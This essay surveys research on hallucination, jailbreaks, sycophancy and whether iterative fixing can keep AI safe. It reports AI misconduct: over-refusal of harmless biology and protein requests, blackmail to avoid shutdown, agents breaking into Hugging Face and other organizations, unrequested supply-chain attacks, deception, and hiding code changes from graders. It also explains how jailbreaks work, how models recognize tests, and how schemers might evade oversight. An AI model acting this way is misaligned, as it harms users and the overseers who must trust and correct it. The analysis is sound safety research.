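Every falsehood the model accepts has a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of falsehoods, so if it accepts a tenth of them, it must write falsehoods at least a tenth of the time. Suppose it also rejects a tenth of the valid text. A calibrated model then puts a tenth of its probability on statements it rejects. Valid statements account for little of that tenth, because each one rejected has a probability of at most 1/|E| and there are far fewer valid statements than falsehoods. Nearly all of it falls on rejected falsehoods, so the model writes falsehoods at least about 20 percent of the time in total, twice its 10 percent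 error rate on the test.

Some facts follow no pattern, so a model can't work them out. If a person's birthday never appeared in the training text, the model can't tell the right date from the 364 wrong ones. The paper estimates how often this happens using a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If a birdwatcher's list of 100 sightings includes 20 species seen only once, the next bird has roughly a 20 percent chance of being a species not yet on the list. Likewise, if 20 percent of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, a base model should get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong.

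The exact bound is weaker for small collections of text. For a perfectly calibrated model, the paper's formula guarantees an error rate of at least about 18 percent with 100 million training examples, but only about 8 percent with one million. Kalai and Vempala had proved an earlier bound of this kind in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). *Innovation* (2026) points out that one form of the earlier bound no longer guarantees any errors once the training text is large enough relative to the number of plausible statements missing from it, and that Kalai and Vempala needed a further assumption to avoid this.

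The argument assumes arbitrary facts, a calibrated model and training text without errors. Real text contains errors, which should make the model's output less accurate. When facts follow a pattern, though, a better model can learn it. When OpenAI's researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered two or three in each of ten trials. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 spelled the word out and correctly counted one.

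### Why they don't say "I don't know"

Post-training could teach a model to admit what it doesn't know, but most tests discourage this. If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns none, a model scores higher on average by guessing. Even a random birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, while "I don't know" is certain to score zero. Of the ten popular tests examined in the 2025 paper, nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty, including SWE-bench, in which models repair real software.

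A penalty for wrong answers changes when guessing improves a model's expected score, as in the earlier example of training rewards. The paper sets the penalty at *t*/(1 − *t*) points, so that answering raises the expected score only when the model's confidence exceeds a threshold *t*. At *t* = 0.75, this formula gives a penalty of 3 points, though the paper prints 2.

OpenAI's researchers want the main public tests to include such penalties and state the threshold in their instructions. They think adding a few hallucination tests would achieve little while hundreds of other tests still reward guessing.

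The same researchers argue that hallucination is avoidable, although their theorem seems to imply otherwise. They describe a program that would never hallucinate because it answers only what it can with a calculator and a database of questions and answers, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. The theorem's lower bound does not apply to this program because it does not try to reproduce the distribution of ordinary text. Post-training can move a language model in the same direction. Abstaining may not require a strong model. OpenAI gives the example of a small model with no knowledge of Māori, which can simply answer "I don't know" to a question in that language, whereas a model with some knowledge of it has to estimate how likely its answer is to be correct.

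Other papers are more pessimistic. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that some baseline rate of hallucination is guaranteed and that bad scoring only adds to it. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can match the truth on every possible input. The disagreement is partly about definitions. If any mismatch with the right answer counts as hallucination, then "I don't know" apparently counts too, which makes hallucination unavoidable. Most users would consider an honest "I don't know" a different and much smaller failure.

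The scoring theory would be weaker if models kept guessing even when developers rewarded abstention. The TruthRL experiment, described earlier, and the recent improvement in GPT-6 Astra instead support it. *Do LLMs Know They Are Being Tested?* (2025) also notes that merely praising caution or confident brevity can change how many answers are hedged and how many are confidently wrong, even when the questions are equally hard.

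Other evidence fits the theory without testing it directly. *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models on 142 factual questions, each asked once in full and once without saying whom or what it was about. The models asked for clarification on only 33.7 percent of the incomplete questions and answered the rest as if nothing were missing. The five models' rates ranged only from 31.7 to 35.9 percent, as one might expect if they had learned under similar incentives. But the study did not vary the scoring, and OpenAI's definition of an error excludes questions whose meaning depends on missing context.

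*Refusing the Impossible* (2026) tested 17 models on 270 programming requests, many of them impossible to fulfill. Two thirds of the resulting hallucinations were fabrications without any caveat. Ten of the twelve requests involving nonexistent packages from npm, a registry of JavaScript software, fooled at least 16 models. The theory predicts this if programming tests give no credit for pointing out that a package doesn't exist. But stronger models hedged more often, so ability seems to matter as well as incentives.

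### Why safety training leaves openings for jailbreaks

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt proposed two causes of jailbreaks in *Jailbroken* (2023). The first is competing objectives. Training teaches a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. An attacker can word a request so that refusing it conflicts with one of the other two goals. For example, the model might have to disobey a harmless-looking instruction in order to refuse.

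The second cause is mismatched generalization. Pretraining covers many more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model may understand a request in an unusual format without having learned to refuse it in that format. Wei and colleagues found that GPT-4 could follow requests in one kind of encoding and sometimes gave harmful answers to them. The less capable GPT-3.5 Turbo could not follow such requests, so this weakness came with greater ability.

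The team used the two ideas to design attacks. For each of 32 harmful requests based on the developers' own red-teaming, at least one of 28 attacks worked on GPT-4 and at least one worked on Claude v1.3. Claude's results also show the limits of repairing one weakness at a time. Claude resisted every role-play attack, apparently because Anthropic had trained it to, and even refused a harmless request framed as role-play, but other kinds of attack still worked on it.

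The team had no access to these models' training, so its evidence for the two causes is indirect. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls these causes a prominent hypothesis and says researchers still don't understand well enough why safeguards fail. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports further support for mismatched generalization from a model that could resist certain attacks separately but not in combination.

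The competition between goals is partly built into the training formula. InstructGPT's formula, for example, rewards answers that people prefer but penalizes the model for moving too far from the base model. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) calculates the highest reward a model can reach at each distance from its base. Generating several answers and keeping the one with the highest score already comes close to this limit, which suggests that better optimization methods can add little reward at a given distance. A better base model or a more accurate reward can still improve results.

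Wei and colleagues predicted that larger models would not become robust without matching safety work. A larger model that became robust without such work would count strongly against their theory. Two findings agree with the prediction. AISI found that capability explained only about a tenth of the variation in robustness, and robustness within one model differed greatly between heavily defended subjects and others.

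Their view of filters has held up less well. They argued that a filter less capable than the model it guards would miss attacks that only the model can understand. Yet some of the largest gains since then have come from classifiers, including ones that need little compute and screen all traffic. Some of these classifiers may avoid the problem because they read the main model's internal activations and can draw on its understanding of the text.

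### Does a jailbreak exist, and can anyone afford to find it?

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) prove in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* that a prompt can bring out any behavior that still has some probability after training, however small. They treat the model as a mixture of two writers, one well behaved and one badly behaved, with the bad writer having a small share α. The prompt is evidence about which of them is writing. If each sentence in the bad writer's style multiplies the odds in its favor by e^β on average, *n* such sentences multiply them by e^(β*n*). Those odds start at about α, so the bad writer becomes the more likely one after about log(1/α)/β sentences, and making the effect reliable takes some more.

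Because of the logarithm, making a behavior much rarer barely lengthens the prompt needed to produce it. With α at one in a billion and β at 7, within the range the team estimated for Meta's models, a prompt of about three sentences is enough. Making the behavior another million times rarer adds only two sentences.

Wolf and colleagues tested this on a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. They trained a copy to be disagreeable and gave the copy's sentences to the original as a prompt. The original turned disagreeable after roughly three sentences, as predicted, and a protective system prompt delayed this by about one more sentence. They also found that β was about five times as high in this model as in its pretrained version. They conjecture that RLHF makes bad behavior rarer but easier to single out with a prompt.

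The proof assumes that the bad writer stays bad whatever the prompt, and that the two writers remain distinguishable as the text grows longer. Real models don't divide cleanly into two writers, and the experiments had to use a retrained copy of the model as a stand-in for the bad one. The experiments also concerned personality and political opinions, and a model that becomes rude after three sentences won't necessarily give correct instructions for a weapon.

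Even if the assumptions hold, the theorem limits only how long the prompt must be, not how much work it takes to find one. A ten-digit safe code is short, but there are ten billion possible codes. Wolf's team avoided such a search by taking sentences from the copy it had trained to misbehave. Anyone can do this with an open-weight model. An outsider attacking a closed model has to train a different model as a stand-in and hope that the prompts also work on the target. In Mitra's tests on Gemma, prompts mostly failed to transfer even between generations. The attacker must also get past classifiers and account bans, which the theorem doesn't cover.

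Suppose that one in 10,000 of an attacker's prompts works and each costs 50 cents to try. Finding a working prompt then costs $5,000 on average. A fix that makes working prompts ten times rarer raises the average to $50,000, which could put off most attackers. The fix makes no difference under the theorem, because a working prompt still exists.

The claim that some prompt exists is hard to refute by testing, because a failed search may have missed the prompt. Under the theorem, developers can fully solve the problem only by removing the behavior entirely, so that α is zero. Filtering the training data is an attempt to do this.

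### Why models agree with people

The usual explanation for sycophancy is that people favor answers that agree with them, so a model trained on their choices learns to agree. Sharma's team found such preferences in 2023, but later work suggests that they are fairly weak. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three public preference datasets. In each, the more validating of two answers was preferred more often than the less validating one, but by only 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. The preference was often strongest where agreement was appropriate, such as when the user was right.

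The exceptions could still do harm. In Chatbot Arena, where the public votes on models' answers, the margin was 23.4 points when the user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim. A weak preference can also grow during training. The same researchers, at Meta, trained versions of a small Llama model with automated graders that either emphasized a value such as supportiveness or favored its opposite. The two groups' rates of inappropriate agreement differed by 0.3 percentage points after 10 steps and by 3 points after 1,000. The researchers had picked values likely to have this effect, and values chosen at random moved the rate in both directions.

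Yao and colleagues looked for the stage of training at which sycophancy appears. They tested 13 versions of open models from five families, including base models, supervised fine-tuned versions and preference-trained versions. They asked each multiple-choice question with and without a sentence such as "I think the answer is B". They then used the model's probabilities to measure how far its own answer led the suggested one and how much of that lead the suggestion removed.

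Every base model already deferred to such claims. Each gave more weight to a professor than to a stranger known to be unreliable, and post-training mostly kept this order. In 196 of 200 comparisons between pairs of sources or wordings, the same one was more persuasive to both the base model and the released model trained from it. This deference is reasonable to learn from ordinary text, where an expert's answer is more likely than a stranger's to be correct. But part of the deference was cruder, since mentioning an option without endorsing it had at least half the effect of the professor's claim.

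The results were different when Yao's team objected to a model's answer, telling it that the answer seemed wrong without offering a reason or an alternative. The three base models that could be tested this way mostly kept their correct answers. All the post-trained models gave in more often than their base models did. The released versions typically abandoned more than half of the correct answers they held least firmly, and between 6 and 52 percent of those they held most firmly.

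Preference training can't be the only reason models give in. In the Tülu 3 family, models gave in most often after supervised fine-tuning, and less often after the preference training that followed. In OLMo 2, the problem grew at every stage. People's preferences could still have contributed indirectly, since the example answers used in fine-tuning may come from models already trained on preferences.

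These results help explain why earlier studies disagreed about the origin of sycophancy. Perez's team measured agreement with an opinion stated in the prompt, and that agreement is present before post-training. Other researchers measured whether models gave in to objections, and they blamed post-training. Yao and colleagues also warn that a model can change its answers less often while giving the user's claim just as much weight. Post-training increased the margin by which models favored their own answers by a factor of two to twenty, so a user's claim with the same weight changed fewer answers. It also made the models harder to correct when they were wrong.

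The evidence comes mainly from testing models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions and two-turn conversations. Larger models that reason before answering may behave differently.

Some sycophancy also depends on what the product adds to the prompt. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a short profile of the user before the question, inappropriate agreement rose in all 14 models they tested, by an average of 7 percentage points. The increases ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of a different person had little effect. The profiles were synthetic, so these figures don't predict rates in real products. But a developer that adds a memory feature could bring back sycophancy without retraining the model.

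### What more rounds of fixing can achieve

If these theories are right, better scoring should reduce guessing on factual questions. Models can learn to abstain, and the remaining obstacle is that developers want to do well on tests that penalize abstaining. The improvement will probably stay limited to short questions until tests of programming and research also give credit for admitting that something is missing. Any model that has to answer from memory will still make errors about rare facts, though larger models and search can make them less frequent.

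Models' tendency to give in to objections also looks correctable. One released model in Yao's study, Qwen2.5 Instruct, usually kept its firmly held answers when a user proposed a different one. More balanced training examples should help more models do the same. Deference to claims in the prompt will be harder to reduce because models learn it in pretraining and need some of it to use the information users give them.

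Over-refusal should decrease as models get better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, as in the threshold example. But when a researcher and a poisoner send the same words, the model has to guess which one is asking, and a partial answer can only limit the harm if it guesses wrong.

Developers can make jailbreaks rarer and harder to carry out, but the theories give no reason to expect developers to eliminate them while the dangerous ability remains in the model. Attacks also won't necessarily keep getting harder, because each new skill, language or type of input adds to what safety training must cover. A more capable release can be easier to break than its predecessor if the developer doesn't extend the training to match.

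## The argument for optimism from iteration, tested against the record

An optimist can accept that developers will never remove every jailbreak or false answer. The argument from iteration requires only that they repair faults before the faults become disastrous. It has four premises:

1. Failures appear while they are still tolerable.
2. Developers can correct the failures they see.
3. Corrections last, and they carry over to stronger models.
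4. Correction keeps pace with capability.

The argument needs a separate premise about speed, because a company could fix every fault it found and still fall behind if new models introduced dangerous faults faster than it could fix them.

### Who makes the argument

OpenAI's version, which it calls iterative deployment, is to release models of gradually increasing ability and learn from how people use them. Jan Leike, then the company's head of alignment (the work of getting AI systems to behave as people intend), made a similar case for research in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022). He wrote that many problems become much easier once researchers have a system that basically works and a way to measure whether each change improves it. One such measurement was how much time and effort people need to make a safeguard fail. By that standard, the rise from 10 minutes to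 seven hours that AISI measured is the kind of progress Leike hoped for.

Leike's goal was also limited. People would only have to build a system that is better than they are at alignment research and check its work, rather than align a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than they are, by themselves. Leike expects checking to be feasible because judging work is usually easier than producing it. At NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, a paper takes perhaps 1,000 hours to write and 12 to review, yet separate committees agree on whether to accept it 77 percent of the time. Much of that agreement could arise by chance, since two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would agree 62.5 percent of the time. In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, Leike still described alignment as a problem "that we can actually iterate on".

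Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope made a more confident argument in 2023. They held that AI is easier to control than people are, because developers can adjust a model's internals directly and run many controlled experiments on it. They put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1 percent, according to Steven Byrnes's critical response, *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose* (2023). According to Oregon State University's *The conscience of AI*, Pope had already won a $50,000 prize for an essay arguing against the "sharp left turn", a scenario in which a model's abilities suddenly spread to new areas but its good behavior does not.

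Others expect people to have time to adapt. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in 2025 that AI will transform the economy over decades. Boaz Barak, who works on alignment at OpenAI, points out that capability has so far grown continuously. In *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), he expects many increasingly large accidents long before any catastrophe, giving people "more than one chance to get it right".

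By January 2026 Leike had moved to Anthropic. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), he wrote that the first models trained heavily with reinforcement learning, such as o1, o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, cheated and deceived more than he had hoped. He had written a worried internal memo about this in 2025, which "didn't age well". In Anthropic's automated audits, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did much better than the models released four months earlier, and Opus 4.5 did better still. Modest additions to the training data and rewards had nearly eliminated one group of failures, which included blackmailing people to avoid being shut down. Leike was more optimistic about alignment than he had ever been, but he stressed that researchers were still working "on easy mode", with models whose output they could read and understand.

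### Where critics expect iteration to fail

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, agrees that trial and error works well in most technical fields. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), he argues that humanity will probably survive if developers can see problems and work on them, so anyone who wants to reduce the risk should study the cases where developers can't.

Wentworth describes a software executive who pays programmers to reduce the error messages on a dashboard. The programmers stop reporting errors, and the software fails silently. Wentworth thinks RLHF works in much the same way. It rewards answers in which people see nothing wrong, so it removes some faults and makes others harder to notice. In another example, someone asks an AI to design a cheap fusion generator for the garage. The design works, and nobody thinks to ask whether it can easily be turned into a bomb.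 Leaded gasoline also passed its engine tests, because the harm took decades of widespread use to appear.

The essay divides worlds too sharply into those where iteration works and those where it doesn't. Most fields get some feedback, even if it is late or incomplete, and researchers can sometimes turn a hidden problem into one they can experiment on. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (2025) considers a middle case, in which developers start with an AI that accepts correction in familiar situations and carefully work toward one that accepts it everywhere. Even its author thinks that trying to build a superintelligence this way would probably fail.

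Eliezer Yudkowsky objected in 2022 that although researchers can learn a great deal from weak systems, they must get the first system able to kill everyone right on the first try. Some problems may not arise until a model is powerful enough to cause them, and others may return after a first patch has suppressed them.

A second attempt at each failed fix makes it much more likely that a developer will repair every fault. Suppose that each of ten generations of models brings one serious fault, and that a fix works 90 percent of the time. The chance that all ten fixes work is about 35 percent. If the developer can try once more whenever a fix fails, it repairs each fault 99 percent of the time and all ten about 90 percent of the time. But a second attempt is possible only if people survive the first failure. *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”*, a reply to Belrose and Pope, argues that the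 developers of an AI that could kill everyone couldn't "thumbs-down, retrain, and try again".

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares developed this objection in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that developers can test their methods only before an AI is able to defeat humanity, but the methods have to work afterward. MIRI, the research institute that Soares heads, compares this in its online resources to testing a colleague named Bob as the pretend dictator of a town before giving him a country. Bob knows that the townspeople can still overrule him, so his good behavior there is weak evidence of how he would treat a parliament if he commanded the army.

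Barak answers that there will be many Bobs, each given a somewhat bigger job than the last. It seems unlikely to him that all of them would hide bad intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at everything else. A Lawfare review of the book identifies three questions that Yudkowsky and Soares leave open, one of which is what happens before the first superhuman system. Four years of releases provide more evidence on that question than on the other two.

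Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, accepts more of the optimists' evidence than the other critics do. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) describes most current models as pretty well aligned and expects developers to succeed in training away faults that are easy to detect. Hubinger worries that developers have faced only the easy versions of the hard problems. People can still read what a model did and judge whether it was wrong, and the models that misbehaved mostly wrote down their bad reasoning where anyone could find it.

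Hubinger gives two reasons why this might change. The first is that a language model can imitate many characters, including a superintelligent schemer. A weak model imitates the schemer badly, so training doesn't favor it, but a stronger model could do it well and earn high rewards. The second, which Hubinger considers the greatest danger, is training a model on long projects such as running a company. Money and influence help with almost any such project, so training may produce an agent that seeks them. If the agent also behaves well during training to protect its goals, it earns the same reward as an honest one, so training doesn't correct it. In early 2024 Hubinger put the chance of a catastrophe from this cause at 20 to 25 percent. Developers had done little training of this kind when Hubinger wrote the essay. OpenAI has since begun to sell agents that work for days or weeks, though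 this doesn't show how it trained them.

### Loud failures and quiet ones

Many failures since 2022 have appeared early enough to do limited harm. Users noticed Gemini's historically inaccurate images, GPT-4o's flattery and Grok's praise of Hitler, and the companies stopped all three. These faults were easy to see because an ordinary person could recognize the output as absurd or offensive.

The break-in at Hugging Face fits the premise less well. It was survivable and led to new safeguards, but Hugging Face disclosed the attack four days before OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out. The harm also depended on the agents' goal. They seem to have been looking for information about a scoring program, and OpenAI had chosen neither that goal nor the attack.

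Faults that users are less likely to notice or report have lasted longer. Few users complain about advice that leaves out the reasons against their plan, and a programmer may not know that a package the model suggested doesn't exist. Outsiders designed tests to measure both faults. The choice of test matters, since a simple check for refusals would have missed most of the sycophancy in Keough's audit.

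Rare faults pose another difficulty, because OpenAI's replays of real conversations can't be expected to measure a fault that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. If a product handles a billion messages a day, a fault that occurs once in ten million will still affect about 100 of them. Users will soon complain if the fault produces rude poems, but they may not complain about a subtle error in a safety calculation until something breaks. The premise that failures appear early is therefore well supported for frequent, recognizable faults, but there is much less evidence for it with rare or subtle ones.

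### Repairs and their upkeep

Developers can usually reduce a fault once somebody has defined it and built a test for it. Prompt injection against Claude Haiku fell from 83 to 7 percent within 15 attempts, and Chen's automated researchers found methods that reduced all ten of the failures they were given. This is the argument's best-supported premise, and even Hubinger expects it to hold for faults that people can detect.

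Few corrections have lasted without further attention. OpenAI's o3 guessed much more than o1, Gemma 3 was easier to jailbreak than Gemma 2, and Claude Opus 4.7 refused harmless biology requests that Opus 4.6 had answered. But many such lapses appeared in tests, and later models did better.

The argument in Leike's 2022 essay requires only that fixes last in this weaker sense. Leike warns against relying on good behavior to carry over to situations that nobody checks, and asks developers to keep supervising capable systems after release. On this view, a fix needs regular maintenance to keep working. That standard is reasonable for sycophancy or false citations, where a lapse of several months does limited harm, but it is much less reassuring for a fault that could do irreversible damage before the next inspection.

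The hardest part of the premise to support is that corrections carry over to stronger models. After the Hugging Face attack, GPT-6 Astra never attacked the targets OpenAI had planted in a similar exercise, even though OpenAI had not trained it on that test. But in AISI's simulations, it completed unrequested supply-chain attacks almost five times as often as its predecessor. Astra's greater hacking skill may explain part of that increase, but this does little to help the optimists' case, because a correction has to reduce a stronger model's attempts to misbehave enough to offset its greater skill.

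Leike's report that Anthropic had nearly eliminated one group of failures, including blackmail, has a similar limit. Six months later, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into three organizations during misconfigured tests. The earlier success may well have been real, since blackmail and overstepping are different faults, but it evidently didn't make Claude respect boundaries in general.

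### Correction and capability at different speeds

Even Barak, an optimist, writes in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) that models have become more aligned on several measures as they have become more capable, but not by enough to match the higher stakes.

OpenAI's simulated coding tasks show how both can be true. On the same work, Astra received 34 serious flags and GPT-5.6 Sol 73. If people gave Astra twice as many tasks because it is more capable, it would receive about 68 flags, almost as many as Sol. With three times as many tasks, it would receive about 102. People are also likely to trust a more capable agent with more important work and wider access, so each flag could represent greater harm. Barak says the length of tasks AI can handle is quadrupling roughly every year. In OpenAI's test of long-running agents, violations became more common as the number of tasks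 grew.

In September 2026, leaders of both OpenAI and Anthropic argued that the speed of AI development itself needed attention. An essay OpenAI published that month predicts that the next few years will bring jumps in capability at least as large as the recent ones, with AI systems increasingly driving their own development. It calls for "extreme caution" and says the company will "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedding outside evaluators in AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry and seeking global cooperation.

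These proposals change the argument, because correction can always keep pace if companies slow down whenever it falls behind. The premise then depends on whether a company will wait, and whether its competitors will too. OpenAI's pauses after the summer's incidents show that a leading company can wait for weeks, but not that it would wait for a year while a competitor moved ahead.

A company that is willing to wait still needs to know when to continue. It could require a safety case, a documented argument that a particular system is safe enough, before a training run or a release. Leike asked for something similar in 2022, writing that the burden of proof is always on showing that a new system is aligned enough. Under that standard, doubters don't first have to show that something has changed since earlier systems. For example, a safety case for GPT-6.1 Astra would have been wrong if it had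 assumed the model would stay within its authorized scope because GPT-6 Astra did. OpenAI's testing of the new model showed that it did not reliably do so.

### From survivable failures to irreversible ones

A critic can accept everything so far and still object that the evidence concerns the wrong failures, because researchers have studied faults that somebody noticed and survived. Hidden faults never enter the record, so their absence from it is no evidence that there are none.

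Barak replies that people move from problems they have already handled to slightly harder ones, and never have to go straight from today's faults to ones that could end the world. Along the way, they learn which methods keep working as models grow. On this view, the habits of testing, reporting and repair matter more than any single fix. For example, OpenAI first faced a mass break-in by its own agents in July 2026. Within weeks, it had built a test that imitated the incident and used it to evaluate its next model.

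That example also shows the limit of the reply, since OpenAI built the test after an attack it could observe. A commenter on Barak's essay describes how this approach would fail if models above some level of ability could reliably hide their intentions and only much more capable models could take over. Researchers could then study bad intentions only in models too weak to hide them, and would have to hope that the lessons applied to all stronger models. Even if capability grew as smoothly as Barak expects, researchers would stop seeing failures long before the danger had passed.

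Researchers can roughly estimate how many faults they have missed by planting faults of their own. Hubinger recommends building "model organisms", models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave in a known way. Suppose auditors who don't know what was planted find 16 of 20 planted faults and 40 natural ones. If natural faults are as easy to find as planted ones, the auditors have found about 80 percent of them, and roughly ten remain. More than ten remain if natural faults are harder to find, as they would be if a model were trying to hide them. Hubinger also hopes that interpretability, the study of a model's internal processes, will help, because a model that learns to act well in a test doesn't necessarily learn to avoid thinking about the test.

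Success with today's models is weaker evidence about far more capable systems than failure would be. Leike compared today's models to a game's easy mode. He argued that researchers who can't win on easy mode shouldn't expect to win on hard mode, but that winning on easy mode doesn't guarantee winning on hard mode. A calculation with invented numbers illustrates the difference. Suppose someone thinks present methods are equally likely to work or fail on far more capable systems. If they will work, there is a 95 percent chance that they also work on current models. If they will fail, there is still a 70 percent chance that they work on current models. Seeing the methods work now should raise that person's confidence that they will work on the more capable systems from 50 to about 58 percent, while seeing them fail now should lower it to about 14 percent.

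With these numbers, we learn much more from a failure than from a success. A critic who thinks that methods that would later fail are more likely to succeed on current models than in this example will learn even less from a success. But it is inconsistent to treat evidence from weak models as worthless when they behave well and as a serious warning when they misbehave, unless there is an explanation for the difference, as there is in this example.

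### Effort and the choice of targets

Another objection is that models improved in the areas companies chose to work on. AISI's robustness results suggest this, so a developer can't expect its next model to be safer just because it is smarter.

Optimists can reply that companies can direct their effort wherever it is needed. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* quotes the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks risk depends heavily on how hard people try. He estimates that international coordination and large investments in safety could lower the risk of an existential catastrophe from misalignment to 7 percent. This is an optimistic view of what effort can achieve, but the remaining risk is still not reassuring.

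This work is also taking less human labor. Chen's agents did in days what might have taken a research group months, and Leike reports that Claude now writes almost all of the research code on Anthropic's alignment team and reads most of the transcripts. If this trend continues, developers could work on many more faults at once.

Automated researchers would still have to decide what counts as a fault. Chen's agents received ten failures that people had already defined, with tests for each. Leike concedes that Anthropic made little progress in 2025 on supervising hard tasks whose results are difficult to judge, and he doesn't know exactly why. A reader of Leike's essay objected that thousands of copies of one model may share a blind spot and confirm each other's errors, whereas human researchers in different groups make different mistakes and catch one another's. Automation would then increase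 the amount of research without adding anyone likely to notice a danger the others had missed, such as whether a fusion generator can be turned into a bomb.

The reply that companies can direct their effort is therefore strong for known dangers. A company that wanted its chemistry defenses to match its biology defenses would know roughly what to do. For unknown dangers, the reply holds only if somebody recognizes the danger in time, which is the point in dispute.

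### Models that recognize tests

A model that recognizes a test may behave well only during the test. Developers add to the problem by repairing whatever their monitors detect. As with Wentworth's silent software, the measured rate of misbehavior falls whether a fix removes the cause of a fault or only its visible signs.

Leike examined whether good behavior in Anthropic's models depended mainly on recognizing tests. Researchers had found a training dataset that made Opus 4.5 much more likely to recognize tests, and removed it. If good behavior had depended mainly on this recognition, removing the dataset should have increased misbehavior. Instead, the final model recognized fewer tests and also misbehaved less. Leike concludes that test recognition had some effect, but a small one compared with the overall improvement in behavior, and adds that this may not hold for other companies' models.

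Evidence from real use also supports the optimists. GPT-5's sycophancy fell in live traffic as well as on prepared messages. Hsu and Arnesen found that six OpenAI models respected warnings more often in real work than in the test, so recognizing a test doesn't always make a model look better than it is. But o3 took covert actions more often when researchers edited its reasoning to deny that it was in a test.

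Real use is the best available check on faults that occur in ordinary work. It can't show how a model would act given a real chance to seize power, because ordinary work offers no such chance. A patient schemer would look the same as an honest assistant until that chance came. Evidence from real use therefore answers most of the objection about flattery, false reports and ignored warnings, but very little of Yudkowsky's objection.

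### Findings that should trouble each side

Belrose and Pope draw much of their confidence from developers' ability to run controlled experiments. The break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents in 2026 happened during experiments that were supposed to be isolated. Two leading companies lost control of their tests, which is a reason to be less confident that failures during testing will be harmless.

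Astra's supply-chain attacks should also trouble optimists, because the model had just done very well on a test based on the previous incident. The persistence of ordinary faults should trouble them as well. A commenter on Barak's essay suggested a fair standard for the approach: before moving on to stronger models, developers should nearly eliminate the failures they already claim to control, such as improper refusals and deleted code. In 2026, GPT-5.5 still refused most of the harmless protein research in one test, and Astra still worked around almost one warning in five.

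Some of the evidence also counts against critics such as Wentworth, who expected training on human feedback to make the remaining problems less visible. In several cases, training has made them more visible. Sol usually failed to mention a broken search tool in its final answer, while Astra almost always mentioned it. Claude Sonnet 5.5 nearly always disclosed code changes that an earlier session had hidden from a grader. Wentworth's argument gives little reason to expect such improvements, though they may not last, since GPT-6.2 then became somewhat more likely to leave out obstacles.

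Astra's perfect result on the planted targets should also lower the confidence of anyone who expects corrections to work only on the cases used in training. Yudkowsky can answer that Astra is still far too weak for the result to matter. He may be right, but the same reasoning would rule out the break-in at Hugging Face as evidence for his view. Hubinger has less to revise because he predicted that developers would fix the faults they could see. His confidence should fall if models trained on long projects stay within their limits even when they could gain by crossing them, but developers have published almost nothing that would test this.
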